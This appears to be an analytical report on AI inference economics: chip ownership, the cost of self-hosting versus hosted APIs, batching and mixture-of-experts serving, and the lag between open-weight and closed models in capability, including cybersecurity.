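All this computing needs chips, so who owns them puts some limit on how much of it users can do for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each to the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could do the same number of simple operations per second.

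Everyone else owned the remaining 29%, including specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI and the big Chinese technology companies. Hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses could therefore have owned only part of that share. The estimate covers specialised server chips and excludes chips smuggled into China.

Most spending on new AI equipment also goes to cloud and other shared facilities. The market research firm IDC (2025) found that these facilities received 84.1% of the $82 billion that organisations spent on AI servers and storage in the second quarter of 2025. Fernandez (2026), writing for IDC, reported that their share passed 86% in the third quarter, which left at most 14%, or about $12 billion, for equipment that organisations kept for their own use.

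Even a small share of a market this large can buy many servers. At $50,000 per GPU, twice the early-2025 price of an H100 to cover the rest of the server, $12 billion would buy 240,000 GPUs, or 30,000 eight-GPU servers, each able to run Llama 3.1 405B. Organisations doubtless used much of the equipment for training or other kinds of AI. But if even a tenth of it went to running large language models, that one quarter's spending would have put about 3,000 such servers in private hands.

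Chip ownership doesn't show where inference runs, because so many chips are rented. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, so most of their computing counts toward the totals for Microsoft, Amazon, Google or other cloud companies. If a hospital rents a GPU from Amazon and installs an open-weight model on it, that GPU counts toward Amazon's total too. The 71% therefore includes closed models, open-weight models that the cloud companies serve by the token, models that customers run on rented machines, and everything else the five companies do with their chips.

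Subtracting the leading developers' use from the total doesn't give the open-weight share either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta add roughly 15%, so the five together probably used less than half. The rest includes open-weight inference, but also smaller developers, models for images and biology, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks, and nobody has worked out how much goes to each.

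The share of computing power left for others may also be shrinking. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled that year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing that much faster than it, they would have 40% within two and a half years.

Even a firm upper limit on the chips that users own would not set an upper limit on the tokens they produce. A hospital's server may produce fewer tokens per chip than a host's machines, because it may sit idle all night while the host serves customers in several time zones. But a small model needs so little computing per token that modest hardware can produce a great many.

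The evidence therefore doesn't support a range for the self-hosted share of open-weight tokens. For models that need a whole server of GPUs, hosts probably process most of the tokens, because the largest developers on OpenRouter are not the ones whose files people download most, and users who try to run models themselves struggle with cost and maintenance. There is no reason to presume the same for small models. If 100 million laptops each processed 10,000 tokens a day, they would process a trillion a day, more than all but six of the hosts on OpenRouter did on 27 November. Neither a gateway's records nor Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips would include this use.

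## Why is a large model cheaper to serve from a data centre?

Batching lets a server read a model's weights once to serve many people, but only if their requests arrive at about the same time. A data centre that collects requests from several continents has enough simultaneous users for this, while an office with one server usually doesn't. This accounts for most of the difference in cost, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how many hours a day the hardware is busy.

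### Fitting the model into memory

All of a model's weights have to be in fast memory before it can answer. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At half a byte per weight, producing one token means reading at least 52 gigabytes. A solid-state drive that delivers 10 gigabytes a second would take more than five seconds to read that much. Data-centre GPUs therefore have their own memory beside the chip, and an Nvidia B200 can read 8 terabytes a second from it.

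This memory is scarce, and a large model needs a lot of it. By simple multiplication, Kimi K3 should take up 1.4 terabytes, but Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) lists the published file at 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The file for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size. Eight B200s hold 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 gigabytes too little. The only eight-GPU Nvidia server that can run the model by itself is the one with the newer B300s, which hold 2,304 gigabytes. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, listed such a server at $53.92 an hour in November 2026, or about $472,000 a year. That was a spot price, so the customer can lose the machine without notice.

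Older chips can also hold the model, but 32 H100s in four servers have little memory to spare and can't calculate directly with four-bit weights. Spheron cites one such deployment in which a single user got 5.8 tokens a second. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

### Reading the weights for one user

During decode, every new token requires another pass through the active weights. This puts a ceiling on a lone user's speed:

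tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which chips can read their memory. Eight chips that each read 8 terabytes a second could in theory produce about 1,230 tokens a second from Kimi K3 (64 terabytes a second ÷ 52 gigabytes a token). *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the serving program vLLM, reports a measured rate of 111 tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's GB300s.

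Part of the gap arises because the chips wait for each other. Each one holds a slice of every layer of the model, and they have to combine their partial results before any can continue. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds this delay to the time spent reading memory and shows that, beyond some number of GPUs, adding more makes each token take longer. In the vLLM team's measurements, going from eight GPUs to sixteen raised the lone user's speed only from 111 to 118 tokens a second.

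Speculative decoding helps more. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that pass the check, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. The eight GPUs reached 331 tokens a second with this method. It works best on predictable text. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for code and similar tasks, but only 2.6 for creative writing.

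### Sharing each read

A B200 chip can do 625 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one four-bit weight, based on the peak speeds given in Cline's *How to Save Millions by Self-Hosting LLMs*. Each token needs only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so serving one user at a time leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

Batching puts the rest to work. Erdil's simplest model covers one GPU, short conversations and a model that uses all its weights for every token. If *b* users share a step, the step takes as long as the slower of two jobs:

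time per step = the larger of *pN/B* and *2Nb/C*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *B* the memory bandwidth and *C* the number of operations per second. The first term, the time to read the weights, doesn't depend on *b*, so adding a user doesn't raise the cost or slow anyone down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The two take equally long when *b = pC/2B*, which is about 312 users for a B200 with four-bit weights. Beyond that, adding users makes everyone wait longer without making tokens cheaper, so the operator does better to start a second copy of the model on another machine.

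The number of weights cancels out of the last formula, so in this simple case the ideal batch size depends on the chip and the number format, not on the size of the model.

Newer chips have made sharing more important. Memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed both rose from Nvidia's A100 to its H100, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that arithmetic speed rose more, which leaves more of the decode phase waiting for memory. A person who uses a newer GPU alone gets faster answers but leaves a larger share of its arithmetic capacity idle. The data centre's advantage therefore comes partly from the hardware, not only from today's prices.

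Long conversations limit how many users can share a batch. For every token of a conversation, the server saves intermediate results in a store called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each user has a separate cache, and the server has to read all of them at every step, so the amount it reads grows with the number of users in the batch and the length of their conversations.

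Cline, which makes a coding agent, worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. The cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 2.8 gigabytes for a coding session of 80,000 tokens. On eight B200s, the memory left over after loading the model could hold 341 such sessions. In load tests, however, the server worked best with 16, producing 390 output tokens a second in total. With 32 sessions it produced no more, and each user's speed fell from 27 tokens a second to 14. Beyond about 36, the server had to delete saved conversations to make room and then recompute them, and its output collapsed.

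In Cline's example, a rough estimate based on a fixed delay and part of the time for reading memory gave about 9 milliseconds per step, but the measured time was 37 milliseconds. The theory predicts the shape of the curve well (a climb, then a plateau), but its estimates of the actual speed can be far off.

### Models made of experts

Most of the largest open-weight models, including Kimi and DeepSeek, are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in a layer. The router picks 16, and two more process every token. The model therefore uses less than 4% of its weights for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But all the weights have to stay in memory, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token.

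This design makes small batches much less useful, because two users' tokens rarely need the same experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of *b* tokens would call on about 896 × (1 − (880/896)^*b*) different experts in each layer, by the formula that Cline applies to Kimi K2.6. For Kimi K3 that gives:

| Users in the batch | Experts chosen, counting repeats | Different experts to read | Tokens served by each read |
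|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 256 | 224 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 613 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 887 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 896 | 18.3 |

Sixteen simultaneous users share little beyond the parts of the model that every token needs. Even with 1,024 users, if tokens are spread evenly, each expert processes only 18 tokens each time its weights are read from memory, while a B200 could handle about 312. Using the chip's full arithmetic capacity would take about 17,500 simultaneous users. In practice, routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, which helps a little. Operators serve far fewer than 17,500 users at once because the data stored for each conversation fills the memory first.

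A batch of hundreds or thousands of conversations needs many chips, partly to store them. Spreading the experts over more chips also lets each chip read only a few experts and apply them to tokens from across the batch. DeepSeek described such a system in an early 2025 overview of how it served its V3 and R1 models. The models used eight of the 256 experts in each layer for each token, plus one more that processed every token. For the decode phase, DeepSeek grouped 144 GPUs into one unit, and each GPU held two experts from every layer, some of them spare copies.

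DeepSeek also published its accounts for 24 hours in late February 2025. The company used an average of 227 eight-GPU servers, received 608 billion tokens of input, more than half of which it had already processed and saved, and generated 168 billion tokens of output. At $2 per GPU per hour, the hardware cost $87,072 for the day. Even if all of that is counted as the cost of output, it comes to 52 cents per million output tokens, compared with the company's list price of $2.19 for R1.

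Running a model across more chips is not always better. The vLLM team says that in very large groups, traffic between the chips can limit the speed each user gets. For Kimi K2.6, which fits on four B200s, Cline got 63% more work out of an eight-GPU server by splitting it into two groups of four, because GPUs in smaller groups spend less time waiting for each other. The models that need dozens of chips are the very largest ones.

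### The price of a token

The cost of hardware per token follows from two numbers, what the hardware costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that time:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Modular's *Inference cost* gives Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s as $47.76 an hour in October 2026. As an illustration, if one person used such a server at 50 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $267 at $48 an hour. If the server instead handled many requests together and produced 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $1.33, or 200 times less.

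Those two speeds are made up, but several teams have measured real ones. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) sent requests at different rates to an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that fits on one chip. The table shows Patil's results alongside those for the Kimi models.

| Case | Hourly cost | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: one user, eight H100s | $48 | 50 | $267 |
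| Illustration: many users, eight H100s | $48 | 10,000 | $1.33 |
| Kimi K3, one user, eight GB300s (vLLM) | $50 (assumed) | 111 | $125 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 requests at once, eight B300s (Spheron) | about $50 | 2,073 | $6.65 |
| Kimi K2.6, 16 long coding sessions, eight B200s (Cline) | $48 | 390 | $34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one request per second, one H100 (Patil) | $6.98 | 255 | $7.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 requests per second, one H100 (Patil) | $6.98 | about 5,300 | $0.37 |

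For the Kimi K3 family, serving 64 requests at once lowers the cost by a factor of about 19 compared with serving a single user, or about 6 if the single user has speculative decoding. These ratios are rough because different teams made the two measurements, but both are far below the illustration's 200.

Cline's $34 looks unusual because each of its requests had about 84,000 input tokens, most of them saved from earlier turns, and only 1,000 output tokens. Cline puts the cost at 42 cents per million tokens, counting everything the server processed. Published figures often differ for this reason. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a cost of 10 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3, while Spheron reports $6.65 for Kimi K3's successor on the same kind of chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* explains that its figures count all tokens in coding sessions where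 most of each request comes from the cache. They also assume a giant cloud company's cost of owning the hardware, about $2.20 per GPU per hour, while the GPUs in Spheron's test rented for about $6.20 per hour.

The age of the chips also affects the cost. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, serving the same models cost up to 2.95 times as much per token on the H200 as on the newer B200. An organisation that buys servers and keeps them for four or five years will spend much of that time competing with hosts that have better ones.

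### Idle hours

A GPU costs the same per hour whether or not anyone is using it. Halving its utilisation, the share of its capacity that does useful work, therefore doubles the cost of each token. Modular calculates that a million tokens cost $4.42 if the server in the illustration produces its 10,000 tokens a second only 30% of the time.

In Patil's tests, the small Llama model cost 24 times as much per token at one request a second as at full load. Across three models and two levels of precision, the ratio ranged from 17.5 to 36.3. An office of 1,000 people who each send 20 requests in an eight-hour day averages only 0.7 requests a second. At one request a second, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model running on two H100s, cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than the $15 that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*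 compares self-hosting to renting a car by the day, which makes sense for a long road trip but is expensive for one trip to the shops.

The fully loaded server isn't a realistic target either. When Patil's H100 reached its lowest cost, half the requests waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first token. To start 99% of answers within 0.3 seconds and deliver the rest of each answer at a readable pace, an operator had to accept fewer requests and pay 13% to 91% more per token, depending on the model.

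Companies with many kinds of work find it easier to keep their machines busy. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner ranks developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic first, because they can train models and run experiments while their users are asleep. Large hosts come next, because they serve many models with different busy hours and can sell cheap overnight processing. An ordinary company with one or two models and staff in one time zone comes last, because it has little to run at night. DeepSeek's overview supports the point about developers, since it describes moving servers from inference to research and training at night.

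Besides hardware, serving a model means paying staff to install it, update the software and respond when the server fails, including at night. A hosted service spreads their salaries over all its customers.

### When running the model oneself is cheaper

Heavy, steady use can make renting servers cheaper than using a hosted API. Cline, for example, processes about 583 billion tokens a month with Kimi K2.6. It rents only enough servers to handle its traffic at the quietest hour of the night, so they are always full, and sends the rest to a hosted API. A million tokens cost 25 cents on the servers and 31.7 cents through the API. By Cline's calculation, this cuts the monthly bill by about 10%, from $185,000 to $166,000.

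That saving, $228,000 a year, is less than the $300,000 to $500,000 that Cline gives as the annual cost of an engineer who can run such a system. Cline's budget of $6 per GPU per hour is roughly what specialist firms charge to supply the GPUs and run the model on them, so a customer may not need the engineer, but another company would then be hosting the model again. Cline advises anyone who spends less than $500,000 a year on APIs not to self-host.

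Small and compressed models need far less traffic to break even. According to *The tokenomics of self-hosted LLMs* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, a 70-billion-weight Llama model can run on one H100 if each weight is stored in one byte, while the uncompressed version may need four. People who already own suitable hardware pay for little more than electricity. A gaming GPU that draws 575 watts and produces 200 tokens a second uses about 12 cents' worth of electricity per million tokens, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A lone user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, but has already paid for the chip. These figures don't account for what a model of that size can't do.

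The speed, power draw and electricity price in that example come from *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025). The paper calculates how long an organisation would have to use its own hardware, instead of paying for a closed model by the token, to recover the purchase price.

| Open-weight models | Hardware in the study | Months to break even |
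|---|---|---|
| Small (24 to 32 billion weights) | one gaming GPU, $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Medium (70 to 120 billion) | one or two A100s, $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | four to sixteen A100s, $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69.3 |

The ranges are wide because the closed models' prices vary so much. The trillion-weight Kimi K2 took 8.7 months to break even against Claude 4 Opus, which cost $75 per million output tokens, and 69.3 months against GPT-5, which cost $10.

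Nearly all of the study's assumptions favour self-hosting. It counts the cost of GPUs and electricity, but not of staff or the rest of the server. It assumes that the hardware runs at full speed throughout office hours, the assumption Patil criticises. If an organisation used its $2,000 GPU for only a tenth of those hours, the best small model would take nearly two years to pay for itself against GPT-5, rather than the study's figure of a little over two months. The study also assumes that two thirds of all tokens are output, which costs more than input, whereas output was about 1% of Cline's traffic.

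The longer periods also depend on API prices staying at 2025 levels. According to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Modular, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so a purchase that would take almost six years to pay off at constant prices will probably never pay off. The result for small models is more reliable, because a payback time of a few weeks would still be short even if the estimate were far off.

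Airbnb reports a much larger saving from a system in daily use. Its customer-support assistant runs on two open-weight Qwen models, one that decides what to do and one that writes the reply. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* that serving the two models costs about $200,000 a year, compared with $6 million for a closed model's API.

The $200,000 covers power and the cost of the hardware spread over its working life. It leaves out engineers, on-call staff, the development of the models and Airbnb's shared computing platform. Zhao and colleagues vouch for a saving of more than tenfold, but not for the exact ratio of thirty. Adding two engineers at Cline's salary figure would bring the ratio below ten. Self-hosting would still be far cheaper, because it would take about a dozen of the most expensive engineers to eliminate the saving.

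The $6 million figure is less certain than the $200,000 one. It is based on the list price of an API that the paper doesn't name, without the discounts that large customers get. The paper puts the volume at around ten million turns of conversation a year, with up to three calls to the larger model per turn and 8,200 tokens per call, which comes to at most about 250 billion tokens for that model. Even if the smaller model processed the same number, $6 million would work out to about $12 per million tokens, nearly all of them input. This suggests that the comparison is with an expensive model, unless the number of turns is several times higher.

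Both studies compare an open-weight model on the user's own system with a closed model on somebody else's, so they change two things at once. Airbnb could have paid a hosting company to run Qwen, which might also have saved most of the money. Cline's comparison uses the same model in both settings, and self-hosting saves 21% per token on servers that are never idle, and 10% overall. So the large savings in these studies probably come mostly from leaving an expensive closed model rather than from moving the computing.

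For some users, cost isn't the main consideration. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to outside companies can accept a high price per token if the total is modest. Pan and colleagues put the price of an A100 that can run Llama 3.3 70B at $15,000, which is little for a hospital even if the chip sits idle most of the day. Airbnb also had reasons besides cost. Because it held the weights, it could train the models on its support policies and tune the servers to its own traffic.

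### Where the gains stop

With batching, more traffic lowers the cost per token only up to a point. Patil's H100 came within 18% of its lowest possible cost at 25 requests a second, and Cline's server was full with 16 coding sessions. Once a company has enough traffic to fill one group of machines, ten times the traffic requires about ten groups, and the cost per token hardly changes.

For the largest mixture-of-experts models, one group of accelerators is expensive but within reach of many companies. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $3.8 million a year if they were B300s at Spheron's November price. Small hosts serve the model, and Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one of them has offered it since its release day without a partnership with Moonshot.

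Big developers keep some cost advantages because they can fill idle hours with training and commit to hardware for years. In February 2026, according to mlechner, an H100 cost little more than $1 an hour on a three-year contract but $6.88 on demand from Amazon. However, a host that is confident of its traffic can sign the same kind of contract and fill many of its idle hours by serving more models.

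The lower cost of serving explains why large models run in data centres, but not why a few developers lead the market. Customers on Vercel's gateway paid almost eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones in August 2026, so the leaders are not winning on price. If a government shut down the biggest hosts of an open-weight model, medium-sized hosts could serve it at nearly the same cost, provided they could get enough chips.

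## How far behind is a model that people can run themselves?

In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was about as capable as the best closed model had been three months earlier. Running that downloadable model takes a server with eight of Nvidia's newest GPUs. People with a single gaming card have to use a much smaller model, and the evidence suggests they are closer to a year behind.

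These figures combine two delays. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model of any size matching it. The hardware lag is the extra time until a model that good fits on particular hardware, such as one server, one graphics card or a laptop.

### From closed to downloadable

The simplest way to measure the open-weight lag is to take an open-weight model and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so figures from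 release days show it at its shortest. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which is the relevant lag for organisations that can't use Chinese models.

Epoch AI used a looser rule. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, which has a margin of error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent leading closed model that the best open-weight model might plausibly have matched. It resampled the test results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the runs. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

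Raschka's rule resembles the strict version, so a lag of three months in December looks like a big improvement on six. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* also uses Artificial Analysis scores, and it already showed lags of 2 to 3.5 months in mid-2026. Estimates can differ by months even for a single model. The tracker matches DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, with a closed model almost ten months older. SemiAnalysis averaged four tests and found DeepSeek V3 nearly level with GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

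Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, a research group. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4.4 months, which means the closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. According to Mozilla, both kinds of model can do tasks of less than eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve, so the difference matters mainly for tasks in between.

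In cybersecurity the lag seems to be somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3 on a separate Epoch AI index.

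| Measurement | Capability tested | Period | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Mozilla, from METR data | Length of tasks | Report of September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

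### Why the real gap is probably longer

Developers can train a model on problems like those in public tests, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. If so, estimates based mainly on public tests understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

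The gap also varies with the kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's Sol on one test of operating a computer through typed commands, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8, according to figures that Mozilla collected mostly from the developers. But Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in professional work graded by experts, which by the usual Elo formula means Fable would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. When a model had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. An organisation would therefore notice a larger gap when using a model to review thousands of pages of contracts than when using one to help with short programs.

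Counting unreleased models would make the gap longer, because all these measurements start when the public can use a closed model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. The released version differed from the announced one, but OpenAI clearly had something close to o3 almost four months before its customers did. Laboratories may hold back a model for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and outsiders usually can't tell for how long.

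However, AISI's tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

### What fits on one machine

In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models that run on different kinds of hardware. The best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that could run on one GPU scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the best closed model. A user limited to one server therefore gave up more capability than a user limited to open-weight models.

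But "one server" and "one GPU" cover a wide range of machines. An organisation that can afford the eight-B300 server Kimi K3.1 Pro needs has no hardware lag. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32.

In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that an RTX 5090, a gaming card, can run a model with up to about 40 billion weights. This assumes about half a byte per weight and some memory set aside for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI then drew trend lines through the scores of the best models under that limit and the best models of any kind, and measured the time between the lines. The smaller models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The larger gap on LMArena fits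 Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune small models to particular tests, though LMArena votes are also an imperfect measure.

Long answers tighten the limit. Epoch AI estimates that a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gigabytes of memory for the conversation alone. That leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights in February 2026. Its hosted form, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. Closed models had passed that level by April 2025 at the latest, so the total lag for a model that runs on a gaming card was at least ten months. That is consistent with the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found in 2025. A copy compressed to fit on the card may score a little lower than the hosted one.

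On that index, the gap between closed and open-weight models was larger than the gap between large and small open-weight models. The small Qwen was about three points behind Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model of the time, which was about eight points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mozilla found the reverse seven months later. The two indexes use different tests, but the best open-weight models had also become much larger. Moonshot's models went from a trillion weights in April to 2.8 trillion in July, while gaming cards still had 32 gigabytes of memory.

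Laptops can run even smaller models. In May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI released o1-mini, DeepSeek released a model with eight billion weights, which take up less than five gigabytes when compressed. It scored about the same as o1-mini on Epoch AI's two knowledge and reasoning tests and on the Artificial Analysis index. But o1-mini was also a small model, so DeepSeek's model was further behind OpenAI's best.

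### One capability on three kinds of machine

o3 is a convenient example for adding the two lags because Epoch AI has scored it and its later equivalents on the same index.

| How people could use it | Model | Date | Score (90% range) | Days after o3's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a service | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 (144 to 154) | 0 |
| As a download | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (142 to 153) | 100 |
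| On a gaming card | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion weights | 25 February 2026 | 144.9 (141 to 151) | 315 |

The open-weight lag was 100 days, and the hardware lag for a gaming card added another 215, for a total of a little over ten months. An organisation with a server didn't have to wait for a model small enough for a gaming card. Qwen3-235B takes up about 120 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, which fits easily on eight H100s.

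Both Qwen models score slightly below o3 and count as equivalents only because the margins of error overlap so much. The lags would be longer if a model had to score at least as high as o3. Kimi K2.5 scored higher, but it came out in January 2026, nine months after o3. The small Qwen would not count as having caught up at all. Counting from OpenAI's announcement of o3 instead of its release would add 117 days to every figure.

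### How long control at the service lasts

If a government shuts off a closed model on the day it launches, the public loses access to the newest capability until an open-weight model catches up. Recent experience suggests this takes three to seven months for someone with a suitable server, and perhaps ten months or more for someone with a gaming card. The wait is shorter if the government acts later. If it had shut off o3 on 16 June 2025, two months after release, a user with a server would have waited 39 days for an equivalent. Shutting off o3 in December 2026 would withhold almost nothing, even from someone with a gaming card.

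Controlling access to the service can therefore restrict the newest capabilities for a limited time, but it can't take back older ones that people can already run themselves. A rival company or army without access to closed models still stays behind by the length of the lag, because the frontier keeps moving. But the lag only delays criminals from gaining a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses first.

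A government can't know in advance how long it has before an open-weight model matches today's best closed models, because every measured lag describes how long it took to match an older one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match those jumps.

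CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing, in Lawfare in June, that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. The argument gets stronger with time, though. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that by October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

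### Will the lag shrink or grow?

The main reason to expect a shorter lag is that it has been shrinking. In the tracker's data, the open-weight lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, and later at 4 to 7 months. Distillation can also help open-weight developers catch up. According to Mozilla, the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would match closed models in about eleven months.

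Such extrapolations deserve little trust. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that date.

The opposite case starts with computing power. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, but 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Closed developers also have far more users to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models continually on users' feedback, which would be hard for outsiders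 to copy.

Whether open-weight models are catching up or falling further behind does not look established, because the measured shifts are small and the methods vary. Closed models have certainly moved ahead quickly since October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put the new Kimi three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index when its hosted service opened on 23 October. Six weeks later the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), although a change in the tests could account for some of that. On Epoch AI's index, the average open-weight lag also rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

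Decisions by a few companies could change the open-weight lag faster than any trend. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, while publishing some of its other models. If the leading Chinese developers all offered their best models only as a service, the lag would start growing by a day every day.

The hardware lag seems more likely to grow than to shrink. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for gaming cards were improving faster than frontier models, by 125 points a year against 80 in LMArena's ratings. But the best open-weight models now need far more memory than a gaming card has, and longer answers use more of the card's memory. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will fit on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Osman runs a company that works on local AI and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic. The tracker rates GLM-5.2 about equal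 to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. On that forecast, hobbyists would be able to run a model as capable as GPT-5.4 about 21 months after its release, twice as long as they waited for one as capable as o3.

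## What can be stopped at a hosted service?

Until an open-weight model catches up with the best closed one, anyone who wants the closed model's abilities has to send requests to the company that runs it. That company can turn away a customer, refuse a single request or shut the model down. Most of the evidence on how well these powers work comes from the companies' own reports, which cover only the abuse the companies detected.

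### Checking who the customer is

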